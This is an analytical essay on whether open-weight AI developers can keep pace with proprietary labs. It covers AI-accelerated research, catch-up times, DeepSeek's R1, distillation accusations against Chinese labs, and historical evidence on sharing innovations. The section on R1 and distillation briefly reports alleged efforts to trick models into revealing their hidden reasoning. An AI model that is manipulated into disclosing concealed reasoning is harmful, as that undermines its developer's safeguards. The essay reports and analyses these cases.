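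However, developers can also fund research without keeping their models secret. Alibaba can support Qwen from its other businesses, and investors have funded Moonshot. Lambert expects revenue to eventually determine who can keep improving models quickly, but he wrote in the Interconnects essay that economic limits hadn't yet held back the growth of open models.

### Labs use their own models for research

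The leading labs use AI agents to write code, run experiments and monitor training. If a better model makes research faster, the lab that has it can build the next one sooner. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, though the evidence from that autumn is stronger.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running finished models. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of agents in a day.

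The share of tasks that agents complete doesn't translate directly into faster progress, because people still have to choose the tasks and do the ones agents can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to measure progress itself. Over eleven weeks, researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the performance of released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

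The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took this to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the result surprised them. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4 percent under even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

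They also stress that speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In Greenblatt's model, if research compute stays the same, research labour has to increase about 2.6-fold to produce that speedup.

The estimate of twice the earlier pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other labs' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes, as advocates of sharing do, that its rivals could make good use of what it knows.

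Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In its stock market filing, Anthropic had said only that it might cross this threshold imminently. Anthropic also treats faster research as a commercial necessity in the filing. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

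Proprietary labs can use their best models for research before anyone else. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, about fifteen weeks before the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public. Open developers can use AI for research too. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is useful for running experiments. But agents need chips, and proprietary labs can run more of them. An open developer with an equally good model but a tenth of the compute would get less research out of it.

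Proprietary labs may not all benefit equally. In July, scaling01 fitted trends to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, Z.ai 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. Anthropic's figure depends partly on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, and without that model it drops to 18.1. Even then, Anthropic was improving faster than both open developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, but OpenAI was improving more slowly than Z.ai.

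### Scarcity and variety

Supporters of open-weight developers reply that scarcity makes a lab more efficient and more willing to take risks. That advantage lasts only until richer labs adopt the more efficient method, so the reply depends on those labs being slow to change. Epoch AI thinks efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold gap, but doesn't rule it out if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

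The open group wouldn't be ahead even if the proprietary labs all pursued the same ideas, as Stoica complains they do. Suppose three proprietary labs with 1,000 units each run exactly the same experiments. Together they waste 1,600 of their 2,400 units of research, but each lab still has the results of 800 units, twice what an open lab could get from perfect sharing. Duplication on this scale would, however, be a good reason to think the whole field could move faster with more openness.

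A variety of approaches could matter more than the arithmetic suggests. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured progress came from a few large changes, separated by long periods of small refinements. If the next large change is a design that no proprietary lab is trying, spending more on the current design won't uncover it, and five teams with different ideas have a better chance of finding it. However, if the new design is better only at large scale, the team that thinks of it may not be able to tell that it works. And if an open developer proves that it works and publishes it, the proprietary labs may gain more from it than the developer does.

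## The view that open developers advance by following proprietary breakthroughs

Some observers think proprietary labs make the large advances and open developers follow. In their view, a rich lab does expensive research and takes the lead with an impressive model. Other developers then work out what the lab did and catch up by using it in their own models. Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, see this cycle throughout the history of language models. They think open developers take half as long to catch up each time.

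Following proprietary breakthroughs would explain how an open lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can stay only a few months behind. It would also limit open developers' speed, because a follower that takes less and less time to catch up ends up moving at the leader's pace unless it makes breakthroughs of its own.

The followers may also push the leader to move faster. The investor Tomasz Tunguz thinks competition from open models speeds up the whole market. One of his examples is that OpenAI halved the cost of running its models, though this is better evidence of price competition than of faster progress in what models can do.

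### How long open developers take to catch up

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into three eras and give each its own tests. They set the best score on each test to 100, express every other model's score relative to it, and average the results. They ran most of the tests themselves, with each open model on the software and hardware in use when it came out. They measure catch-up time from the release of an early proprietary model in the era to the release of an open model that scores at least as high.

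| Era | Tests | Proprietary model | Open model that caught up | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1-405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and others | o1 | R1-0528, an update of DeepSeek's R1 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, 2025 onward | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
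| Agentic, 2025 onward | The same four | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. The first era's tests cover school mathematics, short programs and general knowledge. The second era's tests cover competition mathematics and very hard academic questions, and the third era's cover long tasks such as software engineering and web research. Open developers also started the second era closer to the leader. Meta's Llama-2-70B was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas R1 was 12.1 points behind o1.

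The claim that catch-up time halves each era rests on two steps, and only the first is close to a halving. Kimi K2.6 took 56 percent as long as R1-0528 had, and GLM-5.2 took 71 percent as long. GPT-5.2 is arguably a better target than Opus 4.5 because it scored higher on these tests, but using it gives a weaker trend. Cloutier and colleagues follow most experts in starting the era with Opus 4.5 because of its reliability.

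The first step depends just as much on which models one compares. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek's V3 came within 1.4 points of it that December, about seven months later. If that pair replaced the first, the catch-up times would be roughly seven, eight and a half, and five or six months, which shows no clear trend. The first catch-up time also depends on the choice of tests. Mistral announced in December 2023 that its Mixtral model matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard tests, which would make that time nine months instead of 17.

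An open model that catches up with the first model of an era can also still be behind the frontier. The average time between leading proprietary releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. At those rates, proprietary labs could make about 2.4 more releases in the time it took an open model to catch up in the first era, 2.2 in the second, and 2.9 or 3.6 in the third. Measured in releases, open developers haven't become quicker at catching up, although each release may now be a smaller improvement.

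Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that developers can train for public tests. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own composite, yet they prefer Fable for daily work. They also don't think the recent lags look short because American labs now spend longer on safety testing before release, because OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, while the equivalent delay for Fable was about 114 days.

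Six months earlier, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thought the gap was holding steady at about six months and would most likely stay between six and nine, even though a new open model sets off talk every four to six months that it has never been smaller. His estimate of the current gap roughly matches SemiAnalysis's latest times of 4.8 and 6 months, but the two accounts disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. Estimates of the lag at many dates are better evidence on that question than a comparison of three eras.

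Lambert also described developments that could end open developers' pattern of catching up to proprietary labs, such as a way to merge and share parts of expert models, or a hundredfold fall in the cost of training. Lambert thought such a discovery was most likely to happen in China because its labs build on one another's work.

### From o1 to R1

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of an open developer following a proprietary lab. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered, and did far better than OpenAI's earlier models on mathematics and programming. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning before each answer. It didn't publish the algorithm or the training problems, and it hid the model's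 raw reasoning from users.

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model that November. In December it released V3, which it then built R1 on, and in January 2025 it published R1's weights with a report on the method. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 calculations to train and o1 perhaps ten times as many, though the o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o.

Just knowing that the method worked must have helped. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Once one lab has made a breakthrough, others know that the effort will succeed and put more into it. Similarly, after DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The rival scored 80.3 percent on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2.

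DeepSeek then knew from OpenAI's public hints where to look, but it still had to work out much of the method itself. Its report describes two other approaches it tried unsuccessfully: training a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, and searching through many possible solutions as a chess program does. A developer that had OpenAI's recipe wouldn't have needed to try them.

DeepSeek developed much of the rest itself. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. It had also designed V3, which was cheap to train and run.

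DeepSeek may have used o1's outputs as well. OpenAI accused it of tricking o1 into revealing its hidden reasoning, according to Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in Interconnects. DeepSeek has extracted data from American models since at least late 2024, according to an American government advisory described in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Data extracted that early could have contributed to R1.

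But DeepSeek also trained a version using reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, notes that this version still learned to reason, though less efficiently and with somewhat odd results. So o1's outputs could have saved DeepSeek time, but the method didn't require them. OpenAI probably helped more by showing which direction to pursue. It's hard to say how much more, because every major lab was publishing research on letting models reason longer before answering by mid-2024, and DeepSeek might have reached the same method without o1, only later.

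### What distillation can transfer

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match a larger one's full set of probabilities for the next word. An outsider who pays for access sees only the finished text, so developers usually use a simpler method. They send the stronger model many prompts, collect the answers, throw out the bad ones and train their own model to predict the rest word by word. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* puts a typical dataset at about a million prompts. The answers are much more useful if they include the stronger model's reasoning, so distillers try to get models to reveal it.

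*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, says a developer can also use a rival's model to clean errors and duplicates out of training data and to grade a new model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that the grading matters much, because it gives messy results and a model like Fable 5 costs too much to use this way.

Distillation works best when a developer enters a field in which it has little data. A few good solutions to physics research problems, for example, can get its model to the point where some of its own attempts succeed. The developer can then switch to reinforcement learning, where most of the computing power goes to generating the model's own attempts. The developer also has to build the practice tasks and the software that checks the answers, because it cannot get either by collecting a rival's text.

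Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Some of its evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
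| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models distilled from R1 kept most of its ability on MATH but lost much of it on harder tests. According to Epoch AI's comparison, distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Such a large difference between the two tests suggests that neither is a good guide to general ability.

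Epoch AI therefore looked for broader evidence. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, although the small models do noticeably worse on tests of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

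Distillation doesn't need an enormous dataset. DeepSeek trained the Qwen models on 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI states that the Qwen models had access to R1's full probabilities, but this seems to be a mistake, since DeepSeek describes training on written examples. The result is therefore more relevant to outsiders, who can also collect written examples if they can see the model's reasoning.

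### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and gives these totals:

- MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.
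- Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- DeepSeek had over 150,000. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, to grade answers, and to suggest replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors.

Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and supports stricter chip controls, but its accusation that the companies collected the data is hard to dismiss because the evidence is so detailed. Its further claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on such data is much harder to establish.

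Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all from MiniMax and Moonshot. That was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on V4 because it was so small.

The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA have since accused six companies of distillation in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, reports that the agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Anthropic published a second report a day later. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts one Alibaba operation alone at 151 million exchanges,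 more than nine times the February total for all three companies.

Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and distillation a common practice that American companies also use. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, Georgetown University's CSET observes that an earlier ministry statement about Kimi K3 denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that everyone does it.

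CNAS argues that distillation must be helping, because competent companies in a fierce market wouldn't otherwise bother. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but the gain may be modest, since distillation is cheap enough to be worth doing anyway. CNAS concedes that measuring the gain would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Comparing finished models doesn't establish its size. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding, but that may be because those skills are easiest to distil or because Chinese developers concentrate on the skills that customers pay for.

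### The case that distillation is not the main story

It is hard to explain Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by distillation. Z.ai got all of the model's improvement from longer post-training, apparently mostly reinforcement learning, where a rival's outputs help least. In an August 2026 essay on the model, Lambert therefore looks for other reasons why Z.ai keeps up.

Lambert thinks timing is probably the most important explanation. Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, which Z.ai can use to keep improving its scores. This explanation doesn't favour the open group, since it implies that the American labs have much better unreleased models and that the measured catch-up times are too short. Z.ai also focuses somewhat more on public tests, which affect its share price. GLM-5.3 handles only text and probably has a narrower range of skills than its American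 rivals.

Skill is another reason. Z.ai has worked on GLM models since 2021 and has close ties to Tsinghua University, and Lambert thinks it probably uses compute much more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic. Finally, American data companies have started selling practice tasks for reinforcement learning to Chinese labs. These may include many of the same tasks that the leading American labs use. CNAS had cited China's weak data industry as a sign that Chinese developers depend on distillation, so a growing trade in these tasks weakens that argument.

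In the February essay on perpetual catch-up, Lambert thought constant distillation probably explained much of how open developers stayed close, but that reinforcement learning was making it less relevant. By August, Lambert no longer considered distillation the major factor. The timing of recent releases supports this, at least for the strongest teacher models. Kimi K3 came out only about five weeks after Fable 5, too soon for much distillation from Fable. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), only one of the distillation cases the company had found by August involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

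However, a developer can follow the proprietary labs without distilling their models. If Z.ai buys the practice tasks that American labs use, or trains for coding agents because Anthropic proved that customers would pay for them, it still depends on those labs' lead. Lambert's essay is a good argument that distillation isn't the main way open developers keep up, but it doesn't show that they would be as far along without the proprietary labs.

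Methods that open developers published first are better evidence of independence. Besides GRPO and DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention, they include a more efficient attention design and a new way of passing information between layers, both of which Moonshot used in Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, credits such methods for K3's efficiency and notes that Moonshot had published two of them with code. However, a proprietary lab may have invented a similar method earlier and kept it secret. Most of these methods also make models cheaper to train or run, and none has opened a new era as o1 did.

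### What proprietary developers take from open ones

Proprietary labs also learn from open developers, but this is harder to trace because the labs needn't disclose which published methods they use. Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, but treats them as hearsay.

The clearest example is Cursor, a smaller company that makes a coding tool. It used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Fortune also reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling. But Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights, so this was one open developer learning from another.

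Cursor avoided the cost of building a strong model from scratch. The leading labs already have strong models, so they have more to gain from published methods than from open models, especially methods that reduce the cost of training. If the labs adopt such methods, open developers are contributing to the proprietary advances that they then have to match.

### Whether open progress would slow without access

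If open developers depend heavily on proprietary outputs, their progress should slow when they lose access to them. ByteDance offers a rough comparison because its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade its own researchers in 2023 to distil rival models and accepted that progress would be slower. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, notes that several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation went on to overtake it. ByteDance is one of China's richest technology companies, so it probably didn't fall behind for lack of money. But it is a single company, and it may have fallen behind for other reasons.

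More evidence came in the autumn of 2026, when American labs got better at blocking distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to the new safeguards. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safeguards also slowed Moonshot, which began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

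These reports are the best evidence so far that distillation affects the pace of open development, but they come from unnamed people and concern delays of weeks or months. GLM-5.5 also has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Z.ai's previous models, and such a large step could easily cause delays for other reasons. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs like models three or four times its size. Since 19 November, new American limits on renting chips abroad have made the two causes of delay hard to separate.

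Beren, whose own company also distils from other models, expects that completely cutting off distillation wouldn't hamper Chinese labs much. American labs pay human experts to write out solutions, and Chinese labs could do the same in China. They distil because it is cheaper and quicker. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distil* similarly predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

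Open developers would also still have each other's models. CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has acquired a skill from an American model, the others can freely distil it from that company's model. The strongest American model often isn't the best teacher. Lambert notes that open research projects have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better.

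A cut-off should therefore have the most effect when a proprietary lab develops a skill that no open model has yet. Suppose the next era begins with such a skill, and the proprietary labs manage to protect their outputs. If open developers still catch up within about six months, distillation can't have mattered much. If they take a year or more without losing more access to chips, it probably did. Either way, they would know that the skill was possible and could see what the proprietary models did with it. An open developer would have to start an era itself to show that open developers don't need a proprietary breakthrough to follow.

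## Whether disclosure speeds up innovation

Disclosure appears to speed up the improvement of existing designs, but there is less reason to think that it helps people find new ones. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can rerun the past two years of AI development with every developer sharing its methods, or with none doing so. It comes from researchers who compared open and secret versions of the same programming contest, and from historians who studied industries in which rival firms told each other how their machines worked.

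### How records accumulate

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) uses data on 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine settings, including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks, Formula 1 racing and a laboratory experiment in which people built wheels. About 85 percent of the attempts come from Kaggle, which hosts data science competitions. Every attempt has a score, so Yin and Wang could identify those that set records.

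In all nine settings, records came in bursts separated by long gaps, and a long wait since the last record usually meant a long wait for the next. Records also became rarer over time, but more slowly than they would if every attempt were an independent random draw. In that case, the nth attempt would beat all the earlier ones with probability 1/n, and the total number of records would grow very slowly, like the natural logarithm of n. If every attempt instead had a fixed chance of beating the current best, the total would grow in proportion to n. The real totals fell between the two.

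Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which a solution has a very large number of parts. Each part has a random score between 0 and 1, and the solution's total is a weighted sum of these scores. On each attempt, an innovator either draws new scores for every part (a radical reset) or keeps the best solution so far and redraws the score of one part (an incremental refinement). Once somebody improves that part, innovators move on to the next one.

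A reset has to beat all earlier resets, so its chance of success falls roughly like 1/n. A refinement only has to beat earlier versions of a single part, and each success moves the search to a part nobody has refined yet. Its chance of success falls like 1/ln n, and the total number of records grows like n/ln n. Between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, 1/n falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, while 1/ln n halves.

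People can refine the best solution only if they can see it. Otherwise, they have to refine a worse one or start over and hope to beat work they haven't seen. Yin and Wang therefore expected records to accumulate faster in open contests, and they tested this on 19 Matlab programming contests. In the early contests, everyone could see every entry immediately. In the later ones, the organisers hid entries for the first two days. Yin and Wang compared these hidden phases with the same period in the fully open contests and with the later, open phases of the contests that began hidden. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records over the same interval.

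The organisers didn't choose the format at random, and the fully open contests took place in earlier years, perhaps with different participants. Comparing two phases of one contest avoids this problem, but the organisers revealed two days of hidden ideas at once, which could have caused a temporary burst of records. Since each comparison avoids the other's main weakness, the result is fairly convincing.

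But a count of records doesn't measure how much each one improved on the last. A contestant who makes the leading program slightly faster sets a record, and so does one who invents a much better algorithm. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, studied fourteen years of such contests. Successful small changes to the leading entry outnumbered successful large departures from it by 16 to 1. So 2.3 times as many records could mean much less than 2.3 times as much progress. The entries also became more alike over time, as contestants concentrated on refining solutions that already scored well.

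### The advantage of holding the record

Secrecy can still be a good strategy for whoever is ahead. In a closed contest, only the record holder can refine the best solution. In the model, the record holder's chance of setting another record falls like 1/ln n, while everyone else's falls like 1/n. Yin and Wang tested this in closed data science competitions. The record holders' success rate stayed nearly constant over long stretches, while the other contestants' rate fell almost exactly like 1/n.

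Some of this difference probably comes from skill. Record holders tend to be good at the task, and as the record rises, fewer of the other contestants are good enough to beat it. So the gap would widen even if access to the best solution didn't matter.

Yin and Wang apply their model to AI. They expect open developers to accumulate advances faster through refinement, and closed leaders to keep improving models that nobody else can examine. However, AI is only partly open. The proprietary labs can see the open developers' best work, but the open developers can learn only part of what the labs' models do, through distillation. In the Matlab contests, openness helped because everyone could see the leading entry. A developer that refines Kimi K3.1 Pro starts about three months behind the frontier, so most of its improvements will set records only among open models. The contests are therefore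 good evidence that open developers improve faster together than they would alone, but weak evidence that they improve faster than the leading labs.

### An experiment with shared code

In *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) also measured the size of the improvements. They ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a website for competitive programmers, using a problem from Harvard Medical School. Contestants had to write a program that identified the gene segments in each of 100,000 genetic sequences, and were scored on accuracy and speed.

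The 733 people who signed up were randomly assigned to three groups with similar skill ratings. In the first group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In the second, contestants could read every submission immediately. The third group worked in secret for a week and then shared everything. Everyone could see the scores and rankings throughout.

| | Secret until the end | Secret for one week, then shared | Shared throughout |
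|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile of final scores | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Sharing discouraged people from taking part. Participants in the sharing group submitted code less often than those in the secret group, and in a survey they reported working an average of 10 hours, compared with 14. Yet the sharing group's best result was much better. Its median score was no higher, so the benefit went to the people near the top. Of the 33 people who submitted code in the sharing group, 30 read other people's code, and they looked at an average of 34 submissions each.

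The sharing group made less than a third as many submissions as the secret group and tried fewer approaches in total, but more per submission. Its submissions still clustered more heavily around a few approaches, which worked well because those approaches turned out to be good. If an early leader had made a dead end look promising, the sharing group might have done worse than the secret group, whose members all searched independently.

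Boudreau and Lakhani ran each version only once, and they warn against assuming that sharing would produce better solutions elsewhere. One exceptional programmer in the sharing group could have raised the best score, and others could then have copied the code. This explanation is less likely because the third group fell between the other two on most measures.

The secret group is a reasonable model of the proprietary labs, which publish their scores but few of their methods. The fully open group revealed unfinished work, whereas open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot usually publish when a model is complete. The group that shared after a week may therefore be the better comparison for them. Its best score was 17 percent higher than the secret group's, and the fully open group's was 41 percent higher.

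Boudreau and Lakhani also paid people in the open group for sharing. Half of the prize money went to the contestants whose code the winners said they had used. Without that payment, participation might have fallen further. DeepSeek gets no such payment when a rival uses its attention design.

### Cheap attempts and expensive ones

A contest entry takes a few hours of someone's time, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $480 million. In one way, this makes sharing more valuable among AI labs, because a duplicated experiment wastes far more money. The open group in the TopCoder contest got the best result with less than a third as many submissions as the secret group, and Lambert expects the same kind of saving among open labs.

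But expensive attempts also slow refinement. A Matlab contestant could change one line of the leading program and submit the result immediately, whereas a developer that reads about a new attention design usually has to train a new model to benefit from it. The Matlab contests averaged about 2,400 entries each, while the open-weight developers together release only a handful of leading models a year. Rivals don't see most of the smaller experiments in between.

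Post-training is more like a contest because a developer can start from a rival's published model. Refinements could spread quickly if open developers were willing to build directly on each other's models.

The TopCoder groups were also equal in size and skill, so their results bear on whether open developers would move faster than proprietary labs given equal resources. The experiment did not test whether open developers could overcome a rival with ten times the computing power.

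### Rival firms that shared their designs

Contestants who give away their code lose at most a small prize, but a firm could lose its business. Even so, some competing firms have shared valuable designs for decades. Allen (1983) named this practice in *Collective invention*, using the ironmakers of Cleveland in northern England as the example. Between 1850 and 1875, these firms spent little on research but told their competitors how they had built their blast furnaces and how well the furnaces worked, so each new furnace served as an experiment for all of them. The firms built steadily taller furnaces and used hotter air, which cut their fuel consumption and costs.

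*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes a better-measured case. Cornwall's copper and tin mines used steam engines to pump out water, and their coal was expensive because it came from Wales by sea. Engineers rated an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot using a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Improved versions of the early Newcomen engine had a duty of 7 to 10 million. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, reached 18 million and later 26 million.

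Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged each mine a third of what it saved on coal and refused to license the invention to engineers who wanted to develop it further. Nuvolari concludes that the patent badly slowed the improvement of steam engines. However, progress didn't resume when the patent expired in 1800. The mine owners were content to stop paying royalties and neglected their engines for about a decade.

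In 1811, a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which published the design and performance of each engine. Around the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine in Cornwall and let anyone copy it. The engineer William Pole wrote in 1844 that a long series of small changes had raised the average duty from 28 million to more than 50 million, and that of the best engines from 47 million to more than 100 million. Pole found it hard to say who had made which improvement.

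The delay from 1800 to 1811 suggests that being free to copy isn't enough and that firms need to exchange information actively. But the journal wasn't the only cause of the gains, because high-pressure steam arrived at the same time and left a lot of room for improvement. Watt also developed his engine under a patent, and it was at least as large an advance over its predecessors as the later doubling. The Cornish record is therefore stronger evidence that sharing helps refinement than that it produces breakthroughs, although Trevithick's engine was a major advance that he gave away.

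Nuvolari gives several reasons for the sharing. Engineers had no reliable theory of steam engines, so they had to learn by comparing results, as AI developers largely do now. The engineers worked for several mines and could win more business by publishing good figures. Investors often owned shares in many mines, so they cared about the whole district. Open-weight AI developers have some investors in common, but they have much more reason to worry about losing customers to one another.

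### How sharing can be profitable

Economists usually expect a firm that shares an invention to lose the profit from it, because competitors adopt it and prices fall. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, explain why this didn't happen in Cornwall and in two other industries. When a new technology is scarce, most of the supply still comes from producers who use the old one, and their higher costs keep the price up. A firm with the new technology can earn a large profit at that price even if its rivals have it too.

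American cotton mills shared improvements to the power loom from about 1817 to 1833, while still competing with hand weavers. The labour needed to weave a yard of coarse cloth fell from 39.6 minutes on a handloom to 8.3 minutes, or by 79 percent. Much of that reduction came from the original power loom, which was largely a British invention. The American improvements made between 1819 and 1835 reduced the time by 48 percent.

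American makers of Bessemer steel also shared their methods from 1867 to 1877, but only with mills that had bought a licence. Over that decade, the price of a ton of steel rail, minus the cost of the pig iron in it, fell from $122 to $27. In both industries, firms became much more secretive or exclusive once the new technology had largely replaced the old one.

It is hard to know how much of this progress the firms would have made without sharing, because Bessen and Nuvolari had no comparable group of secretive mills and young technologies often improve quickly anyway. Their cases show that firms can share important knowledge for a decade or more and still have money and reasons to invest.

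Their explanation fits some open AI developers better than others. The Cornish investors owned the mines, which were the scarce resource. In AI, the scarce resource is computing capacity, much of which belongs to cloud companies. Alibaba and Amazon own large cloud businesses, so they can profit from a model they give away, much as the mine owners did. Moonshot and DeepSeek are in a weaker position because much of the profit from running their models can go to other companies.

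### Whether copying destroys the incentive to invest

The standard argument for patents is that, without them, an inventor pays for the research but has to share the proceeds with imitators. Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, accept this argument for an isolated invention but think it is much weaker when each invention builds on the last and different firms try different lines of research.

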